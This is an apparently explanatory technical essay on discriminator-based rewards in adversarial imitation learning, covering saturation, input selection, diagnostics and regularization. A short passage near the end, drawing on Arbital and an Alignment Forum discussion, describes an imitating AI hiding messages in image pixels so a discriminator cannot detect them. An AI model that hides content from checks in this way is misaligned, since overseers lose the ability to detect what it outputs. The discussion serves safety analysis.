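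### Four samples with almost equal scores

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt, and the discriminator ranks them correctly, with logits of −8.2, −8.1, −8.0 and −7.9. The table shows GAIL's softplus reward for each response and the advantages that GRPO calculates from either reward. For the last column, the discriminator's logit for the worst response is too high by 0.25.

| Logit | Softplus reward | Advantage from logit | Advantage from softplus | Advantage from logit, with error |
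|---|---|---|---|---|
| −8.2 | 0.000275 | −1.34 | −1.30 | +0.51 |
| −8.1 | 0.000303 | −0.45 | −0.49 | −1.52 |
| −8.0 | 0.000335 | +0.45 | +0.40 | −0.17 |
| −7.9 | 0.000371 | +1.34 | +1.39 | +1.18 |

Without standardization, the policy would barely change with softplus rewards, which span less than 0.0001, compared with 0.3 for the logits. Standardization removes nearly all of the difference between the two formulas, because softplus is almost a straight line over such a narrow range. However, the small constant that prevents division by zero still shrinks the softplus advantages, by about 3% at 10^(−6), the value Zhu and Wang use. At 10^(−4), it would shrink them by about 74%.

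Standardization magnifies errors along with real differences. The error in the last column changes D by less than 0.0001, but it gives the worst response a positive advantage. The update therefore makes that response more likely. If the logits had been 1 apart instead of 0.1, the same error would have changed the worst response's advantage only from −1.34 to −1.27.

Training the discriminator does little to correct such errors, because once it is nearly certain that a sample came from the policy, the exact logit hardly affects the loss. For a policy sample, the slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit equals D, which is about 0.0003 here, compared with 0.5 at a logit of zero. The paired loss is also nearly flat when the expert's response already scores far above the policy's.

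GRPO also magnifies score differences when the policy has matched the expert. The true log density ratios are then all zero, so any differences between the scores are errors, and GRPO turns them into full-sized advantages that push the policy in random directions. A simple precaution is to skip any group whose score spread is no larger than the discriminator's typical error.

### How the paired loss can flatten a group

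The loss itself can push the policy's scores together. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting On-policy Adversarial Black-Box Distillation*, prove this for the Bradley-Terry loss in GAD, the distillation method from *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. For one prompt, let the expert's response have a fixed score s_E and let the policy's N responses have scores r_1 to r_N. The loss is the average of

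log(1 + e^(r_i − s_E)).

This function is strictly convex, so its average over unequal scores is higher than its value at their mean. The loss is therefore lowest, for a given mean score, when all N scores are identical. With s_E = 2, for example, two responses that both score 0 give a loss of 0.127, while two that score −1 and +1 give 0.181.

Even so, the scores need not collapse. Cui and colleagues point out that the expert's score and the policy's mean also change during training. The ideal score is still the log density ratio, which usually differs from one response to another. The policy's scores stay different from one another because some of its responses share features with the expert's, so raising the expert's scores also raises the scores of those responses. This effect may be weak for long texts with only one expert response per prompt.

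Cui and colleagues also show that if every score may be wrong by up to η, the order of the scores is guaranteed to stay the same only if the smallest gap between unequal scores is larger than 2η. In the example with four responses, the gaps are 0.1, so errors of more than 0.05 can change the order. They show that the possible effect of an error on the standardized scores is roughly inversely proportional to the group's spread.

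One study measured how often all the responses in a group receive similar scores. It recorded 192,000 groups of eight responses while GAD trained a 3-billion-parameter model on GPT-5's answers, and counted a group as low-dispersion if the standard deviation of its scores was below 15% of the standard deviation of all scores at that training step. About 8.5% of groups met this definition in each third of the training run. In a separate test on a 1-billion-parameter model, doubling the number of responses per group reduced the share only from 8.0% to 6.8%.

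### Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning

Their remedy, Groupwise Reward Geometry Conditioning (GRGC), has two parts. The first adds a term to the discriminator's loss, with a weight of 0.01. This term is the average squared difference between the sorted scores in each group and a template made of evenly spaced quantiles of a normal distribution, centred on the group's mean. For eight responses, the template runs from 1.53 below the mean to 1.53 above it, with smaller gaps in the middle.

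The second part changes the rewards just before the policy update. It standardizes the scores in a group, raises their absolute values to the power 1.5 while keeping their signs, and standardizes them again. This gives more weight to the best and worst responses. For instance, advantages of ±1.34 and ±0.45 become ±1.39 and ±0.27. These steps don't change the order of the responses, so they can't correct a wrong ranking.

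With GRGC, between 1.3% and 1.9% of groups had low dispersion. All of these groups consisted of eight identical responses, for which equal scores are correct. The ranking was also more stable than with GAD. With 10% noise added, the top response stayed first in 91.3% of groups, compared with 79.5% for GAD.

However, both improvements result partly from the added term itself, which pulls every group towards the same spread whether or not its responses differ in quality. GRGC can therefore give clearly different scores to responses that deserve almost equal ones, and the spread no longer indicates whether the discriminator has found a real difference. Scores that rank the responses in the wrong order would also pass the noise test if the gaps between them were wide.

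The benchmark results are better evidence. Cui and colleagues had the model Qwen2.5-72B grade each response alongside a reference answer. A score of 50 means the two received equal grades. The table shows the 3-billion-parameter model's average scores on the main test set after one and two passes of adversarial training.

| Method | One pass | Two passes |
|---|---|---|
| GAD | 48.4 | 48.5 |
| GAD with the spread term only | 47.5 | 49.6 |
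| GAD with the power step only | 48.9 | 49.0 |
| GRGC (both) | 50.2 | 50.3 |

GPT-5-Chat, which produced the training answers, scored 51.2. After one pass, the spread term alone did worse than GAD, which suggests that restoring the spread is not enough to make the reward informative. The two parts together helped for every tested combination of teacher and student, on all four test sets.

GRGC also does better than GAD on tests that need no AI judge. On Math500, a set of mathematics problems, a 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 46.4% before distillation, 44.0% after GAD and 49.6% after GRGC. On IFEval, which uses fixed rules to check whether a response follows instructions, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 68.4% with GAD and 71.0% with GRGC under strict scoring. The main uncertainty is how much the results vary between training runs. Cui and colleagues repeated the grading with five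 random seeds, but always on the same responses from the same trained models.

Their figures on response length suggest a different weakness in GAD's reward. Answers from the teacher, GPT-5-Chat, averaged 329 tokens, and those from the 3-billion-parameter model averaged 339 before training. After GAD, the model's average rose to 438, further from the teacher's, while with GRGC it was 328. A reward that partly ranks responses by length would produce GAD's increase, but the figures alone can't establish the cause.

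### A relevant feature and a poor policy

A discriminator that has learned something relevant can still fail to produce a good policy. In *KlaskTron-IL*, Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea (2026) trained GAIL in a simulation of a robot that plays Klask. In this tabletop game, each player steers a magnetic peg from under the board and tries to knock a ball into the opponent's goal.

To test what the discriminator had learned, recorded expert moves were altered only in the distance between peg and ball. The logit fell steadily as the distance grew, with a Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1, of exactly −1. Staying near the ball is sensible to reward, and the reward used to train the expert included it too.

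The policy nevertheless played poorly. It drifted towards the centre, and its peg ended up in a goal in 20% of episodes, compared with 16% for behaviour cloning. Approaching the ball earned very little reward, because the logit varied by only 0.09 across the whole range of distances and D stayed between 0.50 and 0.52.

Sohm and colleagues do not conclude that this caused the failure. The expert's speed commands stayed within 0.2 metres per second, while the policy's were at their limit of 1.0 on 99.65% of steps. The discriminator may therefore have relied on speed more than on the quality of play. Sohm and colleagues also evaluated only one trained GAIL policy, so another run might have turned out differently.

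The speeds also show that the discriminator had probably learned too little. A threshold on speed would have separated the trained policy from the expert almost perfectly, yet the discriminator's accuracy was only 55 to 60%. Someone looking only at the discriminator's outputs could have concluded that the policy nearly matched the expert.

The probe changes one variable while holding the others fixed, which creates situations that the policy may never reach. It measures how sensitive the discriminator is to that variable, which may differ from how the discriminator ranks the policy's actual moves.

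### The reward margin

Another diagnostic compares the expert's sample with the best of the policy's. Huang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *GLARE*, trained a language model to continue the transcripts of real meetings. Their discriminator learns to pick out the real continuation from a set in which the policy wrote all the others, and its score serves as the reward. They define the reward margin for a prompt as

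Δ(x) = score of the real continuation − highest score among the policy's continuations.

A positive margin means the real continuation scores above all the others. Huang and colleagues tracked the margin with a frozen discriminator and with one they kept retraining. With the frozen discriminator, the margin became strongly negative, so the policy's text scored well above the real human continuations. Policies trained against it also failed to converge reliably. The margin stayed closer to zero when the discriminator was retrained. This fits the idea that a policy learns to exploit a reward that never changes.

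Huang and colleagues warn that a positive margin does not show that the reward distinguishes better from worse samples within the policy's own output. If the real continuation scored +8 in the earlier example, the margin would be 15.9, and it would still be 15.9 if the four responses were ranked in reverse order. A falling or negative margin can come from better samples or from a change in the scale of the scores, so it can't prove that the policy is exploiting the reward.

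GLARE's main result comes from human judges. They compared continuations from five sources, including the real ones, and preferred GLARE's 66% of the time for usefulness and 70% for human-likeness. For the supervised model that training started from, the rates were 58% and 55%.

### Six checks on a discriminator reward

The checks below should use samples from the current policy. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, a reward model trained without any of the policy's responses correctly ranked 76% of pairs of stored responses from other models, but only 59% of pairs of the policy's own. They also prove that a reward can work well for one policy and be almost flat for another. Since the policy changes throughout training, the quicker checks are worth repeating at regular intervals.

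1. Measure accuracy on held-out data, meaning expert recordings and policy samples that the discriminator has not trained on. A large drop from the training accuracy is a sign of memorization. Accuracy near 100% is a warning of saturation, and accuracy near 50% calls for a comparison with a stronger discriminator. None of these values shows whether the policy's samples are in a useful order.

2. Calculate the spread of the logits within each group before standardization, and compare it with the spread over all samples. Leave out groups of identical responses. In control tasks without groups, whole episodes from the same starting conditions can take their place. This check finds flat rewards, but a wide spread may consist entirely of noise or reflect an irrelevant feature. It is also of little use if the discriminator's loss fixes the spread, as in GRGC.

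3. Compare the reward's ranking with known quality on a small set of policy samples. The quality measure could be correct answers, human grades or the true return in a simulator. For text, calculate the rank correlation separately for each prompt, because scores for different prompts are not comparable. This is the most direct way to detect an irrelevant order. Agreement need not be perfect, even for an ideal discriminator. If the policy already chooses a good action more often than the expert does, the density ratio favours the alternative. The check is therefore most useful while the policy is still clearly worse than the expert.

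4. Test how easily the order changes. Adding artificial noise to the scores is cheap, but the result depends on choosing a realistic amount. A better method is to train a second discriminator with a different random seed and a different part of the data, then let both rank the same policy samples. If their rankings disagree, noise is deciding much of the order. If they agree, both may still rely on the same irrelevant feature.

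5. Train a policy on random rewards with all other settings unchanged. This shows how much apparent progress comes from the training procedure or from chance peaks in the results. Success in one such run by Zhu and Wang peaked at 42% during training, for example. Shuffling the discriminator's scores within each group makes an even closer control, because it keeps their spread and removes only their order. If the real reward does better than these controls, its order contains something useful, but the policy may still be learning only a small part of the expert's skill.

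6. Evaluate the policy on the real task, with a fixed test set and several training runs. No other check can establish that training achieved its purpose, but a poor result does not identify the cause. With the same discriminator settings, Zhu and Wang obtained 26% success at a low policy learning rate and 69% at a higher one. The runs also differed in length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap, but the low score alone would have been a poor reason to reject the reward.

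## Deciding what the discriminator may see

When a reward fails these checks, the cause is often the discriminator's input. Giving the discriminator more information about the expert can make it classify samples more accurately but make its reward less useful for training. The policy learns from differences between its own samples, and an added clue can make expert samples so easy to recognize that the policy's samples all get nearly the same reward.

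### Four kinds of expert information

Extra input features describe each sample in more detail. For example, a discriminator might receive motor torques or a camera image as well as joint positions. More demonstrations add expert samples without changing what each one contains. The expert may have had information that the learner will never have, such as the position of a hidden object, and this affects the demonstrations whether or not the discriminator receives it. Quality labels record which demonstrations are good, so they change which behaviour counts as the expert's. A later section covers weighting demonstrations by quality.

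| Added information | How well an ideal discriminator can separate the sources | Overfitting |
|---|---|---|
| Extra input features | Better, or the same | Usually increases |
| More demonstrations | The same | Decreases |
| Facts only the expert had | Better, or the same, if they become inputs | Usually increases if they become inputs |
| Quality labels | Better or worse, depending on which demonstrations gain weight | Increases if a few demonstrations get most of the weight |

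Separability and overfitting need different remedies. Adding 1,000 demonstrations will make memorizing harder for a discriminator that has overfit to 100. But more demonstrations won't help if the gripper is silver in every expert sample and black in every policy sample, because the discriminator can still separate the two by color.

### How an added feature changes the logit

Let s be the discriminator's present input and z a feature that someone adds to it. The probability of seeing both is ρ(s)·p(z|s), for the expert and the policy alike. Dividing one by the other and taking logarithms gives

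log[ρ_E(s,z)/ρ_π(s,z)] = log[ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)] + log[p_E(z|s)/p_π(z|s)].

The ideal logit is therefore the old logit plus a term comparing how often z accompanies s in the two sources. If z is the action, this is the earlier split into a state ratio and an action ratio, which *Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016) derives for GAIL.

An extra input can't make ideal discrimination harder, because the discriminator could always ignore it. In the formula, the added term can be negative for a single sample, but its average over the expert's samples is a KL divergence, which is never negative. This average is zero only if z has the same distribution given s in both sources. *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement* (2019) gives an example in which only one action can lead from a given state to the next, so a discriminator that already receives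 both states gains nothing from the action.

Suppose that z appears in 99% of expert samples and 1% of policy samples, whatever the state. Two policy samples, A and B, both lack z, and their logits based on the state alone are 0 and 1. The absence of z adds log(0.01/0.99), or about −4.60, to each logit.

| | Sample A | Sample B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit from the state | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| GAIL reward from the state | 0.693 | 1.313 | 0.620 |
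| Logit from the state and z | −4.60 | −3.60 | 1 |
| GAIL reward from the state and z | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.017 |

If the states alone barely distinguish the sources, the new feature raises the discriminator's accuracy from about 50% to 99%, but it also makes the gap in GAIL's softplus reward 36 times smaller. If the discriminator is ideal, using its logit as the reward keeps the whole gap.

Standardizing rewards within a group, as GRPO does, restores the gap between samples that all lack z. A different problem arises when one sample has z, which happens in about 7% of groups of eight. That sample's logit is about 9.2 higher than it would be without z. If the eight states are otherwise equally good, it gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. A difference of 1 between the state logits of two other samples would make their advantages differ by only about 0.3. The large advantage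 is useful if z is something the policy should learn to do, but if z is an accident of the scene, the update reinforces whatever the policy happened to be doing.

### When the two sources stop overlapping

If z appears in every expert sample and no policy sample, the ideal D is zero for everything the policy does. GAIL's reward is then also zero and the logit is minus infinity, so even the ideal logit no longer distinguishes sample A from sample B. *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks* (2017) describes the same problem in image generation. If the real and generated images don't overlap, the ideal discriminator is perfect and its gradient is zero almost everywhere. When a discriminator was trained from scratch against a fixed generator, the generator's gradient shrank by five orders of magnitude within 4,000 updates, even in the best case.

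A real discriminator still produces finite logits in this situation, but their size depends on the network and how long it is trained. The logits may rank policy samples usefully if the network gives higher scores to samples that resemble the expert's, but the classification loss doesn't guarantee that it will.

Density-ratio estimates can deteriorate well before the sources stop overlapping. A classifier can be almost perfectly accurate and still estimate the ratio poorly, which Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020) call the density-chasm problem in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*. In their experiments, the problem appeared when the KL divergence between the sources exceeded about 20 nats. The feature z adds about 4.5 nats, so five independent features like it would add about 22.5.

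A one-dimensional example in *Featurized Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) shows the cause. One source follows a normal distribution centred on m and the other follows one centred on −m, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true log density ratio is 2m·x, a line with slope 2m. With m = 4, the true slope is 8, and only about one sample in 32,000 falls on the wrong side of zero. If the classifier trains on 1,000 samples from each source, there is a 94% chance that none of them does. In that case, a steeper line always lowers the loss, so the estimated slope grows without limit. The samples are still ordered correctly because there is only one dimension. With many dimensions, the classifier can also give each one the wrong weight, which changes the order.

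Collecting more data is an inefficient remedy. In a similar test by Rhodes and colleagues, the error fell only linearly as the sample size grew exponentially. They instead built a chain of intermediate datasets between the two sources, estimated the density ratio between each pair of neighbours, and multiplied the results. This recovered the overall ratio almost perfectly with the same 10,000 samples from each source. They tested the method on other density-ratio problems, but not on imitation.

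### Why a trained network can lose the gap

Even where the ideal logit gap between samples A and B stays at 1, a network has to learn it from data. In logistic regression, the precision of an estimated effect depends on the average of D(1 − D) over the samples. D(1 − D) is 0.25 at D = 0.5, but about 0.01 when D is 0.01 or 0.99. Once z is an input, the discriminator therefore needs roughly 25 times as many samples to learn the effect of the state equally well.

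The training process can make this worse. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) studies networks that minimize cross-entropy and learn one predictive feature faster than the others. Samples that this feature already classifies correctly contribute little to the gradient, so the network may never learn the other features. In one experiment, a network with 500 hidden units had to separate two groups of points on a plane. When the groups were slightly too close together for a straight line to separate them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. When they were slightly farther apart, a straight line could separate them, and the network relied on the horizontal coordinate alone. A penalty on large logits changed this, but longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimizer did not.

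In the example, z is the easy feature, so the discriminator learns less from the state. Switching from GAIL's formula to the logit can't recover a difference that the network never learned.

### Features the policy can match

An added feature is useful if the policy can learn to reproduce it. If z means "the gripper is holding the cup", the large logit for samples with z rewards the policy for picking up the cup, and the added term shrinks as the policy picks it up more often. The table assumes that the state logits of A and B stay at 0 and 1.

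| Policy samples with z | Term added if z is absent | Term added if z is present | GAIL reward gap between A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −4.60 | +4.60 | 0.017 |
| 50% | −3.91 | +0.68 | 0.033 |
| 90% | −2.30 | +0.10 | 0.15 |
| 99% | 0 | 0 | 0.62 |

If z is the colour of the expert's gripper, the policy stays in the first row however well it performs the task. The policy may also be unable to match other features because the expert has faster motors or had information that the learner can't get.

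A policy can match some features that aren't worth matching. A person who steers a robot arm with a joystick may pause often, and a policy could copy the pauses without doing the task any better. Very precise measurements can cause a similar problem. *Auto-Encoding Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2022) describes a cart that the policy pushes left or right. If a policy sample differs from the expert's only by a slight change in cart velocity, GAIL's discriminator can still give it a low reward. The paper instead proposes training a network to reconstruct state-action pairs and basing the reward on its reconstruction error, which depends on the whole pair.

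Features that are fixed before the policy acts, such as the layout of the scene, call for a different treatment. The same ratio can be split the other way round:

log[ρ_E(s,z)/ρ_π(s,z)] = log[ρ_E(z)/ρ_π(z)] + log[ρ_E(s|z)/ρ_π(s|z)].

The first term compares how often each source meets the scene z, and the policy has no influence on it. It is zero if both sources meet the same scenes equally often. The discriminator can then use the scene to judge behaviour without using it to identify the source. The scenes usually match for language models, because the expert and the policy answer the same prompts. In robotics, the policy can practise from the starting positions in the demonstrations. Where the scenes can't be matched, importance weights can cancel the term if its size is known or can be estimated.

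### Irrelevant objects in camera images

*Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Żołna, Reed and colleagues, 2019), a DeepMind study, showed how much the visual scene can harm adversarial imitation. The researchers used 100 human demonstrations per task to train simulated robot arms to lift and stack objects. The discriminator received single camera images, without actions, and the policy received GAIL's reward.

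In one task, the arm had to lift a red block. Most of the methods based on GAIL learned this, but they struggled when the researchers added two blocks that had nothing to do with the task. The discriminator had reached perfect accuracy by memorizing where the blocks lay at the start of the 100 demonstrations. Two further tests support this explanation:

- The researchers started the policy's training episodes from block positions taken at random from the demonstrations, so the positions no longer revealed the source. GAIL did much better.
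- They recorded 25 new demonstrations that the discriminator had not trained on. GAIL's discriminator gave the old demonstrations values near 1 but the new ones values below 0.5, so it mistook the expert for the policy.

More demonstrations would have helped here, because block positions in both sources came from the same distribution and the discriminator had only memorized a sample of it. In another experiment, the expert's gripper was a different colour. That difference is real, so it would remain with any number of demonstrations.

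Żołna and colleagues also trained a policy with the reward a perfect discriminator would give, which is 1 for every expert image and 0 for every policy image. The policy could still learn a little, because its training data included the demonstrations. It scored about half as much as their best method on the plain lifting task, and less than 5 points out of 200 when the extra blocks were present.

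Their remedy, TRAIL, uses two "constraining sets" of images, one from the expert and one from the policy, which should differ only in ways irrelevant to the task. By default, these are the first ten images of each episode, before the expert or the policy has done much. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these images correctly, training reverses its loss on them. This makes the discriminator unlearn whatever clue it was using, without anyone having to identify that clue in advance. Using images from a policy that moves at random instead worked about equally well.

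TRAIL also restarts an episode once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. Without restarts, a successful policy would produce images like the expert's and leave the discriminator only irrelevant differences to learn. The next table gives approximate best rewards in the first 12 hours of training. Both methods in it include the restarts, so only the constraining sets differ. Data augmentation means random changes to the images, such as cropping and altered brightness.

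| Task | GAIL with restarts | TRAIL |
|---|---|---|
| Lift, with augmentation | 165 | 155 |
| Lift, without augmentation | 115 | 165 |
| Lift with extra blocks, with augmentation | 30 | 180 |
| Lift with extra blocks, without augmentation | 5 | 10 |

Neither remedy was enough on its own once the extra blocks were present. Spectral normalization, a general-purpose regularizer, improved GAIL slightly but did not solve the task. As Żołna and colleagues point out, the discriminator must be able to locate blocks to give a useful reward, and a general limit on its complexity can't specify which blocks it should ignore.

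Using early images involves an assumption about the task. It removes clues that are visible at the start, such as the layout or the gripper's colour, but would miss a lamp that someone switched on halfway through each demonstration. It would also suppress a useful signal if the first few moves mattered. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (2020) later used the same idea to learn from stored recordings without new practice, again using the first ten steps as the constraining sets.

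### Removing actions from the input

An expert and a learning policy are often easiest to tell apart by their actions. A trained controller may always choose the same torque in a given state, while a learning policy varies its actions to explore. The discriminator can then tell which one produced a sample from the action alone, and learn little about the state. Orsini and colleagues treat the discriminator's input as a setting with four options: single states, state-action pairs, pairs of successive states, or both states with the action between them. *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that imitation was best with a reward that depends only on the state.

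TAD, Zhu and Wang's method, is the most detailed recent case. Its policy is OpenVLA-OFT, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot arm movements. The policy has to put an object on a plate in a simulator, and it starts with a success rate of 26.2%. The expert has the same architecture and a success rate of 93.8% after reinforcement learning. Zhu and Wang collected 12,800 samples from the expert once and never queried it again.

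The table lists their main runs. Success means that the object was on the plate at some point in the episode.

| Discriminator input | Other settings | Discriminator accuracy | Policy learning rate | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State and action | GAIL reward, 100 discriminator updates per step, no regularization | 99.8% | 0.00001 or less | 25.4% |
| State and action | 8 discriminator updates per step, softened labels | 70–80% | 0.00001 or less | about 26% |
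| Eight joint positions | Logit reward, weight decay, samples from the last four batches | about 78% | 0.000002 | 26.2% |
| Eight joint positions | Same discriminator settings | not given | 0.00005 | 68.8% |
| Eight joint positions | The previous run, continued with four policy passes over each batch | not given | 0.00005 | 76.6% |

The first run is the saturated one from the previous section. Weaker training in the second run removed the saturation but did not change success. The third run changed the input, the reward formula and parts of the training procedure at once, and success again did not improve. Success rose only when the policy's learning rate was 25 times higher.

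The runs don't establish that removing the actions made the reward useful. Zhu and Wang also trained the policy with a method in which the expert scores each action directly, and this reached only 28.1% at the lowest learning rate but 81.6% at the highest. A low learning rate therefore held the policy back even with a much more direct signal, and it may also explain why the first two runs failed. There is no run with state-action input at the higher learning rate to compare against. The existing runs also differ in length, and none was repeated with another random seed.

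TAD shows that eight joint positions can be enough for a large improvement. This is surprising because the policy acts only on images and the written instruction, not joint positions. TAD's best run needed five times as many practice episodes as the method with direct scores. Zhu and Wang did not train a behaviour clone on the same expert trajectories, so the results can't show whether the adversarial reward was better than plain cloning.

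### Facts that only the expert knew

A fact left out of the discriminator's input can still influence the expert's actions. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2021) studies experts that act on such facts. The paper uses "imitation gap" for the resulting difference between the expert's policy and the learner's best copy of it. A learner that can't tell two situations apart averages what the expert does in them.

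Their example is a corridor with positions from −N to N. The agent starts in the middle, and the goal is at one end. The expert knows which end and walks straight to it, but the learner sees only the positions within a distance i. When the learner can't see either end, the expert's move is equally likely to be left or right, so the learner chooses each direction with probability 0.5. With N = 10 and i = 1, this random walk takes 81 steps on average to reach position 9 or −9, where an end becomes visible. An agent that picked one direction and kept to it would take 9. The goal is then equally likely to be 1 or 19 steps away, so both need another 10 steps on average, for totals of 91 and 19.

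A discriminator reward causes a different problem in the same corridor. Suppose the discriminator receives the position and the action but not the goal's location. A policy that picks a random direction and sticks to it looks exactly like the expert on the way out. If it finds no goal, it has to turn back, which the expert never does. An ideal discriminator gives D = 0 to every step back towards the middle, so the reward discourages the search that the learner needs.

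Giving the discriminator the location of the goal makes this worse. Half of the policy's outward journeys go in a direction the expert would never have taken, and the discriminator now gives these D = 0 too. The discriminator is more accurate, but the policy can't correct its direction because it doesn't observe where the goal is.

Weihs and colleagues also tested a game in which one door is worth 1 point and opens with a code that the agent must discover. The other doors need no code. One of them, chosen anew each game, is worth 2 points, and the rest cost points. The expert always opens the 2-point door, but the learner doesn't know which one it is, so it can only guess when it tries to copy the expert. Pure imitation scored −0.59, and a group of methods based on demonstrations, including GAIL, scored −0.09. Their own method, ADVISOR, scored 1. It imitates the expert only in states where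 the learner can do so, and uses ordinary reinforcement learning elsewhere. It therefore needs a true task reward, which users of a discriminator reward usually lack.

Robotics researchers still face this problem. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) uses an expert with full knowledge of the scene to train a robot whose arm can hide the objects it is looking for. It addresses the problem by giving the learner more information, namely a memory of earlier observations and a plan computed before the robot moves.

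Similar tests exist for language models, but they use a teacher model instead of a discriminator to score the student's text. The teacher receives extra information that the student won't have, such as the solution to a problem. *PAST* (2026) proves that even a perfect teacher of this kind may teach nothing. In the proof, a student writes T random bits, and an answer is correct if all the bits are equal. The teacher is given the student's last bit in advance and repeats it from the start, so it always succeeds. The student doesn't receive that bit, and without it the teacher's choice is equally likely to be 0 or 1 at every position. The student already writes 0 and 1 with those probabilities, so it learns nothing. With ten bits, it still succeeds about 0.2% of the time.

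The form of the extra information makes a large difference in experiments. *DOPD* (2026) compared several kinds and found that the student did worse with the final answer than with no extra information. An outline of the steps, without their detailed execution, gave the largest improvements, of 8.3 and 10.4 points. The paper suggests that the final answer encourages shortcuts, while an outline conveys something that the student can learn to do. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of such methods, reports that extra information made models that reason at length up to 17% worse in relative terms. These results fit the distinction between information that a learner can turn into behaviour and information that it can't, although they don't measure a discriminator's reward.

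Another remedy is to change the demonstrations. *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, from the online encyclopedia Arbital, proposes that the human expert do the task while trying to make the discriminator mistake them for the AI system. The expert then avoids methods that the system can't copy. This works only if the two have some method in common, which they don't if the human can only walk and the system can only crawl. The expert also has to understand what the discriminator responds to, which is demanding.

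### When the discriminator sees too little

Removing inputs carries the opposite risk. If a policy matches the expert in everything the discriminator can detect, all its samples earn the same reward, so the reward does nothing to discourage other differences from the expert.

TAD's eight joint positions leave out where the object is, how the gripper is placed relative to it, and how far the task has progressed. In one episode, the policy put the object on the plate, then picked it up again and took it away. In the policy's best run, the object was on the plate at some point in 76.6% of episodes, but at the end in only 58.6%. The missing inputs may contribute to this difference but can't fully explain it, since the expert's rate also dropped, from 93.8% to 77.3%.

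A discriminator may also need information from earlier steps. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) deals with tasks in which a single observation doesn't show whether the agent has followed its instructions. Its discriminator takes the whole episode as input. Because the discriminator is trained only on complete episodes, its output is unreliable for unfinished ones, so the policy receives a reward only at the end.

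Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* gives an example in which the discriminator receives all the relevant data and still fails to tell the imitator's output from a person's. People answer a request with photos of cat drawings. The imitator produces similar photos, but with messages hidden in the pixels. A discriminator that can't detect such messages gives these photos the same reward as harmless ones. Sudoku, by contrast, has answers that are easy to check. If people always solve the puzzle, a discriminator can recognize a wrong answer from the imitator, even if the imitator can't find the right one.

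The AI Alignment Forum discussion of *a possible training procedure for human imitators* attributes the problem to its being easier to change an output in an important way than to notice every such change. One commenter considers letting the discriminator inspect the imitator's internal state, which might reveal a hidden message. But a human expert supplies no such state, so the discriminator could tell the two sources apart at once, making the reward useless.

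*imitation and justification* suggests giving the discriminator an input that both the human and the AI system can supply. In Go, each would explain their moves, and the discriminator would receive the explanations along with the moves. It could then recognize a move that serves no purpose a human would give. The policy can learn to write explanations, so it can match this added feature. However, the paper reports no experiments on this proposal, and explanations would also give the discriminator more opportunities to rely on writing style.

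### A rule for choosing inputs

An input belongs in the discriminator if the policy can learn to reproduce the expert's values for that input and if getting them wrong would make the policy worse at its task. The table applies this rule to the four possible cases.

| | Matters for the task | Does not matter for the task |
|---|---|---|
| The policy can match it | Include it | Leave it out, unless the expert's style is part of the goal |
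| The policy cannot match it | Give the learner the missing information, change the demonstrations, or use a coarser version that the policy can match | Leave it out, or make it the same in both sources |

The discriminator might see a coarser feature, such as whether the object is on the plate, instead of the exact path of a demonstrator's hand that moves faster than the robot's. The demonstrations and the policy's rollouts also need the same sensors, units, rounding and sampling rate, because the discriminator can tell them apart by a difference in any one of these.

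One quick test for mistakes in the choice of inputs is to train a separate discriminator on only the opening moments of each episode and measure its accuracy on demonstrations it has not seen. If it does much better than chance before the demonstrator or the agent has done anything relevant, some input reveals the source through the scene or the recording.

The second test is to train two discriminators on the same samples, one with the doubtful input and one without it. Both then rank the same policy samples of known quality. If the extra input raises accuracy but makes the ranking worse, it should stay out of the reward. It can still be useful for monitoring, where a discriminator that isn't used to train the policy can receive every available input and detect differences that the reward misses.

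## Limiting the discriminator's confidence

Even with well-chosen inputs, a discriminator can become nearly certain about every sample. Sometimes this happens because it has memorized a small set of demonstrations, and regularizing it corrects the error. But early in training, the policy is often so poor that near-certainty is justified. Regularization then deliberately makes the density-ratio estimate less accurate so that the reward changes more gradually from poor samples to good ones.

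If every logit shrinks by the same factor, GRPO's standardization cancels the change. Limiting the discriminator's confidence helps only if it makes the logit differences among the policy's samples more reliable, or preserves differences that would otherwise disappear.

### Slower updates

When the discriminator can separate expert data from policy data perfectly, its logits keep growing throughout training. Updating it less often, or with a lower learning rate, keeps the logits smaller, but the reward then lags behind the policy.

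*Model-based Adversarial Imitation Learning* recommends training the policy about three times as fast as the discriminator. But it also recommends making the discriminator about twice as large as the policy network and giving it a high learning rate that decays slowly, so that the discriminator can keep up with the policy's changing behaviour.

### Softer labels and a hinge loss

Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, such as 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy never produces a certain expert sample, the loss for that sample is −0.9 log D − 0.1 log(1 − D), which is lowest at D = 0.9. In this ideal, fully separated case, the largest logit is therefore log(0.9/0.1) = log 9, or about 2.20, and the lowest, for policy samples, is about −2.20. Some software instead spreads a smoothing of 0.1 over both classes, which gives targets of 0.95 and 0.05 and logit limits of about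 ±2.94.

With label smoothing, the ideal output where the sources overlap is 0.1 + 0.8·D*, where D* is the ideal output without smoothing. Unsmoothed logits of −2, −4, −6 and −8 become −1.42, −2.05, −2.18 and −2.19, so the gap between the two worst samples shrinks from 2 to about 0.02. Label smoothing prevents extreme rewards, but it also removes most of the difference between a very poor sample and a slightly better one.

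A hinge loss stops training on a sample once its logit x passes a margin. With a margin of 1, the loss is max(0, 1 − x) for an expert sample and max(0, 1 + x) for a policy sample. A policy sample with a logit below −1 has zero loss, so it no longer affects the discriminator.

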